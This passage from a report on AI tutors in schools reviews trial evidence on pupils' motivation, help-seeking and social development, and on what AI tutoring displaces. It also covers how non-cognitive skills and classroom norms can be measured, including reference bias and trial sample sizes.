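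Software can also encourage students to seek help from people. *Let's Chat* (2022) describes a randomized experiment in large undergraduate courses with a chatbot that did not use generative AI. Its messages raised final grades and increased students' use of academic support such as tutoring. An AI tutor could be designed to encourage this too, for example by suggesting that a pupil who has failed three times ask the teacher for help.

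No randomized trial in schools seems to have compared how often pupils ask a teacher or classmate for help with and without an AI tutor.

### Liking the tool and wanting to learn

Motivation is what gets students to start work and continue when it becomes dull, including when an AI tool isn't there. Students often like AI tools, but they can enjoy a tool while using it without becoming more willing to work without it.

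Students' ratings of a tool can be a poor guide to how much they learn from it. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment in which 50 German student teachers analysed physics data with either a chatbot or Excel. Those with the chatbot enjoyed it more and thought it more effective, but they did not learn significantly more. In the US experiment that gave some students hints before the answer, those students scored lower than the others but felt more encouraged and more independent.

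The mismatch can go the other way. AI Hub for Education also lists a study in which students who had to reflect before seeing a programming hint wrote better reflections but were less satisfied with the hints. Part of the reason is probably that effort is unpleasant in the moment, so students may prefer a tool that removes it, even when one that demands more would do them good.

What the survey asks also matters. Only pupils who had a chatbot can rate it, so their answers can't be compared with anyone else's. Sungu and colleagues used a much better design. They asked both groups about their courses, and since nobody had told the pupils about the AI, their ratings probably didn't reflect excitement or suspicion about it. At UMass Amherst, students in the AI section were far more likely to want careers that use AI intensively. That may well be a real change in motivation, but it is an interest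 in AI rather than in antitrust economics, the subject of the course.

Enjoyment still has some value, because a pupil who hates a tutor won't use it, as the boy who refused to try Amira showed. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte think their tailored chatbot raised scores mainly by getting pupils to complete more modules. Walker and colleagues describe a trial with 58 US high-school pupils in which an AI version of a textbook, with quizzes and feedback, gave pupils a better experience than an ordinary digital textbook and raised their scores, both immediately and several days later.

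### Sorting the results

The table sorts the studies by what happened to test scores or grades and then by what happened to the other outcome. "Flat" means the researchers found no significant difference.

| Study | Learners | Test or grade | Other outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte, tailored chatbot | 2,440 secondary pupils | Up | Up: modules completed |
| AI version of a textbook | 58 high-school pupils | Up | Up: rated experience |
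| Fischer and colleagues | 334 university students | Up | Flat: reading effort |
| UMass Amherst | 57 university students | Flat | Up: engagement, confidence |
| Chatbot for physics data | 50 student teachers | Flat | Up: enjoyment |
| Fütterer and colleagues, added prompts | 241 pupils in grades 7 to 9 | Flat | Flat: interest, effort. Down with strategy prompts: perceived relevance |
| *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* | University students | Flat | Flat: interest, self-efficacy |
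| Sungu and colleagues, AI for teachers | 2,816 secondary pupils | Flat | Down: intrinsic motivation |
| Hints before answers | 199 college students | Down | Up: feeling encouraged and independent |
| Jing Liu and colleagues, Maryland | 2,379 university students | Down | Down: online participation |
| Grace Liu and colleagues | 1,058 adults in three experiments | Down | Down: attempting problems (clear in two of the three) |

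In the five studies with flat test results, the non-test outcome rose in two, stayed flat in two (apart from perceived relevance) and fell in one. Flat test scores therefore don't indicate how motivation or confidence changed. In the three studies with test gains, no other outcome fell. This is mildly reassuring, but three studies are too few to establish a pattern, and none of them measured whether students became more interested in the subject.

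Some of the entries marked "flat" probably hide small gains or losses, because a study with 50 or 60 people will miss almost any realistic effect.

The last column combines very different outcomes, such as completing a module, feeling encouraged and attempting a hard problem. A tutor could easily improve one while harming another. About half of these outcomes are self-reported, so they depend on what students think the researcher wants to hear and on the standard by which each class judges itself. Records of behaviour avoid some of these problems, but they can also mislead, because a pupil can complete a module by guessing.

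Seven of the eleven rows cover university students or other adults. They chose to study or to take part, and they manage far more of their own time than a twelve-year-old. Their habits are probably more settled, so a few weeks with a chatbot might change those habits less than it would a child's. On the other hand, a child at school has a teacher who notices when he stops working.

Only four studies in the table involve school pupils. One gave the AI to teachers, one compared versions of the same chatbot, and one tested an AI textbook. The fourth, a trial by Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte, is the only one that tested a chatbot for pupils against a comparison group. It recorded whether pupils finished their modules but not whether they wanted to learn more.

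## Does it matter whom or what the AI tutor replaces?

Most of the studies of motivation compared students who had a chatbot with students who did similar work without one. A school that adopts an AI tutor has to take the time from another activity, such as worksheets, sessions with a human tutor or class discussions. How much students lose socially depends largely on what they would otherwise have done in that time.

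Suppose that an hour of class discussion a week raises pupils' cooperation by 0.05 SD over a year, and that an hour of worksheets or an hour alone with an AI tutor doesn't change it. Two schools could then use the same software and see the same rise in test scores, but the one that replaced worksheets would lose no cooperation, while the one that replaced discussion would lose 0.05 SD. With the illustrative weights from the two-skill example, this loss would cancel a test gain of 0.075 SD, almost as much as the Khanmigo pupils gained in their second year.

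### Worksheets and practice software

A pupil who switches from solitary worksheets to an AI tutor loses little social contact. In some of the Tennessee schools, the comparison pupils already used practice software in their remedial sessions.

A pupil could still lose out if her school decides that pupils with an AI tutor no longer need an adult. Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, studied 635 pupils in grades 5 to 8 at one US middle school. The pupils practised maths on IXL, a program that picks exercises to suit each pupil. They had no human tutors in the autumn, but in the spring university students tutored them by video twice a week. The tutors checked in on the weaker half for about seven and a half minutes per pupil each session, and helped the stronger half only on request.

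Pupils practised for 25% longer in the spring, and their scores on MAP, the standardized test that the Tennessee trial also used, grew 61% more. Every pupil got a tutor in the spring, so other changes between the two terms could explain part of the improvement. But the result fits the AI reading trials, in which helpers who taught no reading still got children to do more. A few minutes of a person's attention probably make solitary practice work better.

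### A human tutor, in lockdown and after it

Replacing a human tutor takes away a person who knows the pupil. To estimate what the pupil loses, we need trials of human tutoring that measured more than test scores. *Apart but Connected* (Carlana and La Ferrara, 2025) reports such a trial, run twice in Italy, first in spring 2020, when every school was closed, and then in 2022, when schools were open.

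The tutors were volunteer university students who met disadvantaged middle-school pupils online, usually for three hours a week over five or six weeks. More pupils applied than the programme could serve, so chance decided who got a tutor. The trials enrolled 1,059 pupils in 2020 and 1,137 in 2022. Besides maths, the researchers measured three other outcomes:

- aspirations, such as whether pupils wanted to go to university
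- socio-emotional skills, which combined a persistence task, a questionnaire about "grit" and pupils' sense of control over their lives
- well-being, which combined happiness and signs of depression

The table shows the effect, in standard deviations, of three hours a week with an individual tutor. The last three rows come from the Carlana and La Ferrara appendix.

| Outcome | 2020, schools closed | 2022, schools open |
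|---|---|---|
| Maths (grades, passing the year and a test) | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Aspirations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Socio-emotional skills | 0.13 | −0.07 |
| Well-being | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The maths gains were almost the same in both years, but the other gains appeared only during the lockdown. Carlana and La Ferrara suggest that a tutor matters less for aspirations and soft skills when pupils have plenty of other people around them. If so, what pupils lose when an AI replaces a human tutor depends on who else they see during the day. If an AI tutor had raised maths scores just as much, pupils in 2022 would have lost nothing that these surveys detected, but pupils in 2020 might have lost one of the few people outside their family they talked to.

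The difference between the years may have other explanations. About 96% of the 2020 tutors had tutored before and 83% said they wanted to help others, compared with 78% and 56% in 2022. Another serious problem is that 88% of the pupils with a tutor answered the 2020 survey, but only 46% of those without one did. The pupils without a tutor who did answer came from better-educated families, so Carlana and La Ferrara think their estimates of the benefits may be too low, but it is hard to be sure with so many answers missing.

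Human tutoring may benefit the tutor as well as the pupil. Four months after the 2020 programme, volunteers who had tutored scored 0.27 SD higher on a short measure of empathy than applicants who hadn't been given a pupil. Only about a third of the applicants without a pupil replied, so this is weak evidence.

### Tutoring and school attendance

Washington, DC, spent $33 million on tutoring after the pandemic. According to The Hechinger Report, pupils' gains in reading and maths were minimal to modest. In *The Impact of High-Impact Tutoring on Student Attendance*, Lee, Loeb and Robinson (2025) studied whether tutoring also improved attendance.

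The study used daily records for 4,222 tutored pupils in the 2022–23 school year. The city hadn't assigned tutoring at random, so the study compared each pupil's attendance on days with and without a scheduled session. Pupils missed 17.2% of the days without a session and were 1.2 percentage points less likely to be absent on days with one. The reduction was 2.6 points for pupils who had missed more than 30% of the previous school year.

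Programme design seemed to matter. Absence fell by 3.8 points when a tutor had one or two pupils, but by only 0.7 points in larger groups. It fell by 5.5 points in programmes that also met during the school day and at least three times a week. Lee and colleagues estimate that this would add about six days of school a year (180 days × 60% with tutoring × 0.055).

Comparing days can exaggerate the total benefit, because a pupil who moves a dentist's appointment from a tutoring day to another day raises attendance on tutoring days without coming to school more often. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't give an overall effect. Still, a school that judged the programme by test scores alone would have missed what may have been its clearest benefit.

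### Is it the relationship?

These effects may come from the bond between tutor and pupil. Chalkbeat (2024) quotes Ethen, a sixth-grader in Washington whose tutors joked and played chess with him: "I get to finally see someone that's happy to see me". Pupils probably wouldn't say that about an AI tutor.

The DC data can't show that the bond reduced absence, because Lee and colleagues couldn't see whether pupils kept the same tutor. Pupils may also have come because they wanted help with a hard subject, or because somebody would notice if they didn't. If the bond were the main cause, more frequent meetings should help more. They did for older pupils, but among elementary pupils, one or two sessions a week reduced absence by 2.4 points and three to five sessions by only 0.8.

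In the Italian trials, pupils got a tutor's company and teaching together. The gain in their socio-emotional skills was mainly a stronger sense of control over their lives. Carlana and La Ferrara think pupils may have learned from their better results that success isn't a matter of luck. An AI tutor that improved pupils' results might have the same effect.

Studies that separate human attention from teaching are more informative, and Lee and colleagues cite two. In a randomized trial of Check & Connect, a programme in which mentors follow pupils' attendance and progress, absence fell by 22.9% among pupils in grades 5 to 7, though their achievement did not necessarily improve. In a British study of online tutoring, telling tutors and pupils what they had in common raised attendance by four percentage points. These results make it likely that a caring adult improves attendance.

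But a tutor doesn't always have this effect. Lee and colleagues also cite a trial of high-school maths tutoring in Chicago by Bhatt and colleagues, which found large gains in maths and no detectable change in attendance. In that programme, each tutor had four pupils and taught two of them at a time while the other two used practice software. The pairs swapped on alternate days. Gurung and colleagues report that the pupils gained 0.23 SD on the state test, close to the 0.26 SD in an earlier trial with a human tutor every day, at 30% lower cost. Software therefore replaced half of each pupil's time with the tutor with almost no loss in test scores. Nobody compared the two versions on attendance or well-being, so we don't know whether the change affected either.

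The SCALE Initiative concludes that AI-led tutoring doesn't yet have the evidence base or meet the definition of "high-impact tutoring". The conclusion about evidence is fair, but failing to meet the definition means little, because the brief defines such tutoring as live teaching by a human.

A school can use AI to help its tutors instead of replacing them, so that pupils still have a person to talk to. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* summarises the Tutor CoPilot trial, in which 66% of pupils passed the check at the end of a lesson when their tutor had AI advice, against 62% when the tutor did not. With lower-rated tutors, the figures were 65% and 56%. The advice cost about $20 per tutor a year, on top of the tutors' pay.

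### Pairs and a teacher in Sierra Leone

Pupils probably lose the most when an AI tutor replaces class discussion, because that is where they practise disagreeing, listening and being wrong in public. Researchers have hardly tested this. In the Harvard physics experiment, an AI tutor replaced an active class, but for only one lesson per student.

In the Sierra Leone trial, pupils used the AI tutor during lessons instead. *Teaching with Gemini* covers 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 maths classes at 12 government-supported schools. For eight weeks in late 2025, half the classes used Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons, and the others had their usual lessons.

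Pupils worked in pairs. One typed while the other took notes and helped think through the questions, and they swapped roles each lesson. The teacher walked around the room as they worked and led a class discussion afterwards. Many teachers said they had paired a stronger pupil with a weaker one.

Pupils used the tutor much more than in most trials of AI tutors. Classes averaged about 15 hours, more than the 12 the researchers had asked for, and 69% of pupils reached 12 hours. Google classified the chats with another of its models and found that 97% of the messages were about the maths topics. Conversations in which pupils mainly wanted the answer made up 25% of messages in the first week but 5% over the whole trial. In Tennessee, by contrast, pupils mostly ignored the chat. The obvious difference is that in this trial the teacher built the lesson around it.

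After eight weeks, pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher in maths, which would move the middle pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The plausible range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. The researchers equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning, which sounds implausible for such a short trial. The estimate is that high partly because pupils in poorer countries typically learn little in a year, and partly because half the test questions covered topics from the trial period.

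The average hides large differences between pupils:

| Group | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Pupils who started 1 SD above average in maths | about 0.45 SD |
| Pupils who started 1 SD below average in maths | about 0.06 SD |
| Grade 8 | about 0.35 SD |
| Grade 7 | about −0.08 SD |

So the whole gain came from grade 8, and the weakest pupils gained very little. The small loss in grade 7 could be due to chance, since there were only 16 classes. The researchers say that new educational technology often widens gaps, and they suspect that low motivation and poor reading skills hold weaker pupils back. Working with a stronger partner evidently wasn't enough to close the gap, at least in maths.

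Many teachers taught classes in both groups and could have carried ideas from one to the other, which would make the measured gain too small. But every school had a full-time helper who charged the devices and fixed technical problems, and a school that simply gave pupils access to Gemini would not have one.

This design keeps more of a classroom's social interaction than solitary tutoring does, because pupils have to explain their thinking to a partner and to the class. These lessons may even have been more social than the ones they replaced. In focus groups after the trial, teachers contrasted them with lessons in which the teacher stood at the front and talked.

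We can't tell whether pupils became better at working together, because maths was the only pupil outcome the researchers compared between the groups. The arrangement is also fragile. Four teachers asked for enough devices for pupils to work individually, which is reasonable but would leave pupils without a partner.

### Most of the academic day

Alpha School is a network of private schools in the US. Krudy and Miller, in *Can AI Teach a Day’s Lessons in Two Hours?*, count 46 schools in the network. Pupils spend two hours a day on core subjects, and adults called "guides" motivate them instead of teaching in the traditional way.

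During the two hours, Alpha's software, Timeback, assigns each pupil activities at his or her level in various educational apps, such as reading passages with questions, maths practice and a tool for recording speeches, according to Piper (2026) in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*. Much of this is practice software rather than a tutor that pupils talk to. Pupils spend the rest of the day in workshops, which CBS News' *This teacherless school says AI can teach students in 2 hours* describes as focused on "life skills". A place at the San Francisco school costs $75,000 a year.

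Alpha's main evidence is its MAP scores. Its principal, Joe Liemandt, wrote that the average result in winter 2025–26 was well beyond the 99th percentile of national norms. The blog post *Alpha School's Secret Sauce* calculates from the published figures that pupils' maths growth was about 2.5 times the typical amount. Alpha School also projects an average SAT score of 1500 to 1560 out of 1600, but it derives this from MAP scores, not SAT results.

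These scores show that pupils who spend only two hours a day on academic work can do very well in maths and reading. But they can't show that Alpha's method is the reason, because families who can pay Alpha's fees and choose an unusual school differ from other families in many ways. Andrew McEachin, a researcher who helped develop MAP, told Scientific American that the results may reflect who attends the school rather than what happens there.

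Measuring growth instead of final scores helps only partly, because pupils from such families may also learn faster. Growth ratios can be misleading too. If older pupils typically gain two points in a term, a pupil who gains four has "2x growth", even though the extra two points could easily be luck.

Independent reporting is less flattering than Alpha's own figures. *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026) reports internal data showing that only 42% of pupils met Alpha's goal of twice the usual learning in maths and reading. About half of the pupils up to eighth grade missed it in maths. These results can be consistent with an average of 2.5 times the usual growth. For example, if four pupils out of ten grow at five times the usual rate and the rest at the usual rate, the average is 2.6, but only 40% reach the goal. Piper thinks the pupils' growth is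 real but concludes that the published growth scores aren't.

Alpha could improve or weaken pupils' socialization. In a six-hour day, a pupil who studies for two hours and spends four in workshops might work with other children more than a pupil in ordinary lessons. But she would get less practice at Dreeben's norm of achievement, which depends on pupils of the same age doing the same tasks. MAP scores don't measure the overall effect.

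The answer might be different for the 2,600 public-school pupils who, according to Arshad, also use Alpha's software. A district can buy the software without the workshops or the guides. Its pupils would spend the same hours at a screen and might get nothing social to make up for it.

### What remote schooling can tell us

The pandemic provides some indirect evidence about the effects of losing a shared classroom. In the 2021 paper *Students Attending School Remotely Suffer Socially, Emotionally, and Academically*, the psychologist Angela Duckworth and colleagues surveyed 6,576 high-school students in a US district that let families choose between remote and in-person school in autumn 2020. They adjusted for the students' background and for their well-being shortly before the pandemic.

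Remote students reported lower social (0.10 SD), emotional (0.08 SD) and academic (0.07 SD) well-being than their classmates in school. These differences are small but similar in size to the test gains from AI tutors.

The comparison with AI tutoring is loose. Families chose remote school, and those who did may have had more reason to worry about the virus. Remote students also lost lunch breaks, sports and the walk to school, which pupils with an AI tutor in a school building keep. The remote figures therefore look too pessimistic for a school like Alpha. But remote students still had human teachers and classmates on a screen, which a pupil alone with an AI tutor lacks, so the figures could also be too optimistic. They are most relevant to a pupil who does most of her schooling at home with software.

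### Does the teacher get time back?

Supporters of AI tutors often argue that the software gives teachers more time with pupils. If an AI tutor explains fractions, the teacher can lead a discussion or sit down with a child who is having a bad week. In that case the AI tutor replaces the least social part of a teacher's job, and pupils could end up with more human contact.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, and Gurung and colleagues' results suggest that adults' time is valuable when software handles the practice. But a teacher with a large class has little time for each pupil. In Gurung's study, a tutor who gave each pupil seven and a half minutes had only four pupils. The Gemini classes in Sierra Leone had about 36 pupils and 45-minute lessons. Even a teacher who spent the whole lesson going around the room could give each pupil only about 75 seconds, or each pair two and a half minutes.

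The teachers in Sierra Leone used the time to help pupils. Fourteen described moving from table to table instead of lecturing. But two felt overloaded, and one said that children called for help "from all angles" because many had trouble reading what Gemini wrote. The teachers were still working during this time, though perhaps in a better way. It's also unclear whether Gemini saved them time planning lessons, since one teacher said it did and another said planning took longer.

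The trial in Türkiye is also discouraging, because pupils became a little less interested in their courses when their teachers had an AI assistant. The trial didn't show what teachers did with any time they saved.

Schools can also use the saved time to spend less on staff per pupil. In the Chicago tutoring programme, practice software freed half of each tutor's time, and the programme used it to teach twice as many pupils per tutor. That may well have been right, since many pupils who need a tutor don't have one. But a school that plans to use the time for discussion and mentoring has to put those hours in the timetable and keep the staff to fill them.

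## Can norms and non-cognitive skills be measured in a trial?

Researchers can measure non-cognitive skills in a trial, although less precisely than maths, and the most common method can get the direction of a change wrong. Norms are harder to measure because a norm belongs to a whole class. To detect a change in one, a trial has to compare classes with and without the AI tutor, and it needs many more classes than most trials of AI tutors have had.

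### Three ways to measure persistence

In *Measurement Matters*, Duckworth and Yeager (2015) compare pupil questionnaires, teacher questionnaires and performance tasks. They conclude that each has its own flaws, and they don't think any is good enough for comparing schools and holding them to account.

Flaws in these measures matter less in a randomized trial, because some affect both groups equally. If pupils want to please their teacher and so exaggerate how hard they work, but do this equally with and without an AI tutor, the difference between the groups will still be about right. Random errors, such as circling the wrong answer by mistake, make the result less precise but don't bias it in either direction. The main concern is flaws that the AI tutor itself could change.

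On a questionnaire, pupils rate how well statements such as "I finish whatever I begin" describe them. Blad (2015), in *Researchers: Measures of Traits Like ‘Grit’ Should Not Be Used for Accountability*, lists some of the problems that Duckworth and Yeager describe. Pupils may misread a question or have little insight into their own motivation, and small changes may not show up in their answers. Teachers' ratings can also be inaccurate, because a teacher who has decided that Sally is a "good kid" may credit her with self-control she hasn't shown.

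In a behavioural task, researchers watch what pupils do. The Academic Diligence Task, for example, gives pupils three blocks of three minutes on a computer. At any moment they can choose between doing easy subtractions, which they have been told are good for them, and watching entertaining videos. The score is the number of subtractions they solve or the time they spend on them.

In *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, Boon-Falleur, Bouguen and colleagues (2022) tried all three methods in 97 French middle schools that get extra state aid. They also collected each pupil's record of lateness, absence and punishments. Before looking at the data, they asked 114 researchers which method would work best, and 65% chose the behavioural task.

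| | Pupil questionnaire | Teacher rating | Behavioural task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the pupil's discipline record | 0.13 to 0.27 | 0.40 to 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Agreement among the parts of the measure (1 is perfect) | 0.65 to 0.82 | 0.93 to 0.94 | 0.44 to 0.58 |
| Correlation with the same measure a year later | 0.48 to 0.53 | 0.48 to 0.54 | 0.41 to 0.51 |
| Total cost | €44,731 | €12,907 | €50,191 |

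The teacher ratings did best and were by far the cheapest. Teachers could have had the punishments in mind when they filled in the form, so Boon-Falleur and colleagues also checked whether the ratings predicted the next year's records and marks, after allowing for the current year's. The ratings did predict them, and more consistently than the other two measures.

If a research team is visiting schools anyway, the questionnaire and the task differ less in cost than they seem to. Most of the money for both pupil measures went on research assistants in the field and on tablets. The software cost only €540 for the questionnaire and €6,000 for the task, so a team that has paid for one measure can add the other cheaply.

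Teacher ratings can be biased in a trial of AI tutors, because the teacher knows whether the class has one. A teacher who likes the software may overrate pupils' persistence. She may also see less of what pupils do, and Boon-Falleur and colleagues warn that the quality of ratings drops when a teacher has limited contact with pupils. It was also harder to get answers from teachers than from children.

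Questionnaires can reveal something that pupils don't intend to report. Filling one in is a dull task that feels like schoolwork, so researchers have used the share of skipped questions and careless answers as a rough measure of self-control and grit, the tendency to keep working towards long-term goals. *Validation of survey effort measures* describes both as promising.<br>

*Validation of survey effort measures of grit and self-control* examines whether high-school pupils' effort on a survey, such as how many questions they skip, can measure these traits. This method costs nothing extra and doesn't depend on how pupils see themselves. But a pupil may skip questions because she reads slowly rather than because she lacks grit or self-control.

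### Records, friendships and logs

Schools already record absences, suspensions and failed courses for every pupil, so these data are almost free and don't depend on who replies to a survey. Kirabo Jackson's North Carolina index came from such records. But some of them reflect the school as much as the pupil. West, Kraft and colleagues (2016), in *Promise and Paradox*, studied eighth-graders in 32 Boston schools, including five popular charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. The pupils they surveyed at the charter schools were absent about a third less than those in ordinary district schools, yet spent nearly twice as much time suspended, probably because the charter schools punished more readily.

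Randomization removes this problem at the start of a trial, but it could come back if the software changes what teachers see or punish. Teachers may record fewer incidents when pupils are working at screens, even if nobody has become better behaved.

Peer-network surveys measure relationships by asking each pupil to name classmates he or she likes or dislikes. Researchers use the answers to map the class, which could show, for example, whether pupils with an AI tutor have fewer friends in class. Nearly everyone needs to take part, because the map is incomplete if pupils are missing. *The Interplay of Adolescents’ Aggression and Victimization with Friendship and Antipathy Networks* reports on a Chilean trial that randomly assigned eight schools and surveyed pupils three times. It started with 16 classes and 659 pupils, but the researchers dropped three classes, a serious loss in a trial with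 so few. One had only boys, one had too much missing data and too few stable relationships, and one gave unreliable estimates.

A dense network isn't always good, either. In *A Paradox of School Social Organization*, Pinchak (2024) sets out two opposite predictions about schools where pupils have many friends in common. Close ties could help a positive school climate reduce violence, because friends keep each other in line, or they could help pupils resist the adults. A researcher can't tell which is happening from the number of friendships alone.

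Researchers can also have pupils play cooperation games and observe who cooperates with whom. *Reciprocity heightens academic performance in elementary school students* used games and network maps in Chilean primary classes, partly to avoid the usual biases of questionnaires. But players respond to small details. Boon-Falleur and colleagues cite a study in which people behaved very differently depending on whether researchers called the same game the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game".

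The cheapest source of data for a trial of AI tutors is the software's log, which records every request for help. *Researchers Urge Caution in Using Measures of Students’ “Non-Cognitive” Skills* (2015), a press release from the American Educational Research Association, reports that Duckworth and Yeager consider such online records promising. These records don't rely on students' memory or self-image, and they can show change from week to week.

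Behavioural data such as pauses and eye movements have two weaknesses. They can be hard to interpret, since a pupil who pauses for a minute may be thinking or looking out of the window. They can also go missing for reasons connected with what is being measured, as Simmering, Ou and Bolsinova (2019) point out in *What Technology Can and Cannot Do to Support Assessment of Non-cognitive Skills*. For instance, an eye-tracker may lose a pupil's gaze when she slumps in her chair because she is bored.

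The other weakness of a help-seeking log is that the comparison pupils may not have one, as in the Khanmigo trial. In the Medly trial, Harrison and colleagues found that each extra question a pupil answered was associated with about 0.18 more marks on the final test, but they don't call this an effect, because keener pupils may have answered more questions. A log of help-seeking can't show an effect either, unless the comparison pupils use similar software or somebody also counts the questions they ask their teacher.

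| Instrument | What it captures | Cost | What an AI tutor could distort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil questionnaire | How pupils see their own effort, interest or self-control | Low if pupils answer in class, higher with visits | The standard by which pupils judge themselves |
| Teacher rating | Conduct and effort over months | Low | The teacher's expectations, and how much she sees |
| Behavioural task | Effort for a few minutes in one setting | High, or moderate if the team is visiting anyway | Skill at the task, if the tutor taught it |
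| School records | Absence, punishments, failed courses | Very low | Homework marks, and which incidents teachers notice |
| Peer-network survey | Who likes, helps or avoids whom | High, because nearly everyone must answer | Which pupils are there to answer |
| Help-seeking log | Requests made to the software | Very low | Nearly everything, if only one group has the software |

### Reference bias

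Reference bias is the distortion that arises when people in different groups judge themselves by different standards. West and colleagues illustrate it with the statement "I am a hard worker". One child may think a hard worker finishes all her homework well before bedtime and then reviews her notes, while another may think a hard worker takes the assignments home and makes a start. Two equally hard-working children could therefore honestly give different answers.

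The Boston charter schools had more applicants than places and admitted pupils by lottery, so West and colleagues could compare winners with losers. Their survey reached 200 applicants. For each year at one of these schools, they estimate that:

- maths scores rose by 0.11 SD (0.13 SD in a larger group that included applicants who hadn't taken the survey)
- absences fell by about 1.4 days
- self-rated self-control fell by 0.21 SD, conscientiousness by 0.16 SD and grit by 0.12 SD.

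The charter schools improved pupils' maths but lowered their self-control scores on questionnaires. West and colleagues think the lower scores are more likely to reflect pupils judging themselves by higher standards than a real loss of self-control. Charter pupils rated their schools' expectations at 4.5 out of 5 on average, against 3.9 in district schools. A real loss of self-control should also have led to more absences and suspensions, but absences fell and suspensions didn't change.

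This interpretation is reasonable, but West and colleagues admit that their evidence is circumstantial. Only 57 of the 200 applicants hadn't won a place. A very strict school might also raise attendance through rules and reminders without improving pupils' self-control, in which case the self-ratings could be partly right.

*Large studies reveal how reference bias limits policy applications of self-report measures* (Lira, O’Brien and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence. It compares two year groups at each of 562 Mexican high schools, with 206,589 pupils in all. Pupils with better marks rated themselves higher in grit. But pupils whose year group had better marks rated themselves lower than pupils with the same marks in the school's other year group.

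Lira and colleagues used the timetables of 21,818 pupils in a US district to see who shared classes. Pupils with higher-achieving classmates rated themselves as less conscientious, but the achievement of schoolmates they never shared a class with made no difference. Pupils with higher-achieving classmates also gave higher answers when asked how much time someone in their grade probably meant by "a lot of homework".

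The researchers then followed 1,278 pupils from 15 charter high schools. Within a school, pupils who rated themselves higher in self-control were more likely to finish college within six years. Schools with higher average self-ratings, however, had lower graduation rates. Higher scores on the Academic Diligence Task predicted higher graduation rates both within and across schools. Fifteen schools is a small sample, but the pattern matches the one in Boston.

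These results don't necessarily contradict the French finding that the task was the worst of the three methods, because Boon-Falleur and colleagues compared pupils within the same school, where standards are fairly similar. A questionnaire or a teacher may be better for judging which of two classmates is more persistent. The task has an advantage when groups have different standards, which can happen in a trial if the programme changes pupils' standards.

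### How a good programme can look harmful

Suppose a girl does 30 minutes of homework a night and thinks a hard worker does 40. She meets three quarters of her own standard and rates herself 4 out of 5 for hard work on a questionnaire. Her school then starts a programme that persuades the whole class to take homework seriously. She now does 45 minutes but thinks a hard worker does 90, so she meets only half of her standard and rates herself 3. Researchers who relied on the questionnaire would conclude that the programme had made her lazier, although she does 50% more homework.

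Boon-Falleur and colleagues cite a French anti-bullying programme after which pupils reported more violence, while teachers and objective measures recorded less. Pupils probably reported more because they had learned to recognise bullying.

An AI tutor would be unlikely to bias pupils' self-ratings much just by raising test scores. Lira and colleagues estimate that a pupil whose peers are one SD above average rates herself 0.10 to 0.20 SD lower. If an AI tutor raised a whole class's maths scores by 0.08 SD, as in the second year of the Khanmigo trial, self-ratings would probably fall by a few hundredths of an SD at most. The bigger risk is a tutor that changes expectations directly. A tutor that praises every attempt, or that keeps pupils from seeing how hard their classmates work, might lower pupils' standards. Their self-ratings would then rise without any change in what they do, though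 nobody has tested this.

Researchers have several partial remedies. They can ask pupils to rate invented characters, such as a boy who usually finishes half his homework. If one group rates him more harshly, its standards are stricter, and researchers can adjust its self-ratings. These "anchoring vignettes" sometimes work, but they take time and require good reading skills. Researchers can also ask about specific behaviour, such as minutes of homework. This helps somewhat, but the self-control questions in Boston asked how often pupils did particular things, such as interrupting others, and still showed the odd pattern.

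Another option is to ask people after a programme how good they were before it. Lira and colleagues describe a course in interviewing whose participants later rated their earlier skills lower than they had at the time. Improvement measured from these revised ratings agreed better with independent judges than the ordinary before-and-after difference did. A risk is that people who have taken a course may want to believe it helped.

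Questions about beliefs may be less prone to the problem. In Boston, responses to the statement that people can't do much to change their intelligence didn't show the odd pattern, perhaps because pupils can respond without comparing themselves with anybody.

### When half the class has the tutor

The homework question that Lira and colleagues used to check self-ratings can also help researchers study norms. It reveals the standard pupils judge themselves by, which distorts self-ratings but is what researchers studying norms want to know. They can measure a norm by asking pupils what others in their class expect, or by watching how pupils react when somebody breaks it. Either way, the result describes the class.

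How a trial should assign an AI tutor depends partly on whether pupils without the tutor change their behaviour too. In a hypothetical class, pupils each ask the teacher about two questions a week. Half of them get the tutor and start asking only one. With fewer hands going up, raising one feels more conspicuous, and the other half drop to 1.4. The trial compares the two halves and reports a fall of 0.4 questions a week. Compared with a class that had no AI tutor, the fall was 1.0 for the pupils with the tutor and 0.6 for their classmates. If both halves had fallen equally, the trial would have found no effect.

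A spillover occurs when a tutor affects pupils who were not assigned to use it. Spillovers can distort test scores, for instance if pupils pass on what the tutor taught them, but for norms they are close to inevitable. Harrison and colleagues assigned individual pupils to Medly, a design that was sensible for a four-week test of revision but could hardly detect a change in how a class behaves.

Cluster randomization solves most of this by keeping each class together. Classes in the same building still share corridors, friends and often teachers, so a study of school-wide norms may have to randomize schools. Cluster randomization also makes reference bias worse, because students in different classes may not judge themselves by the same standard, as students in one class roughly do, and the tutor could widen the difference. Self-ratings are therefore least trustworthy in the design that suits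 norms, which makes tasks, records and observers more valuable.

### How many classes does it take?

Pupils in a class resemble each other, because they share a teacher, a neighbourhood and each other's company. The twenty-fifth pupil in a class tells researchers less than the first pupil in a new one. A standard formula gives the smallest effect that a trial has a good chance of detecting:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √[(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m) × 4/J]

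- The result is in standard deviations of the outcome.
- ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between classes. If it is 0, classmates are no more alike than strangers. If it is 1, they are identical.
- m is the number of pupils measured in each class.
- J is the total number of classes, half with the tutor and half without.
- 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of passing it if the effect is real.

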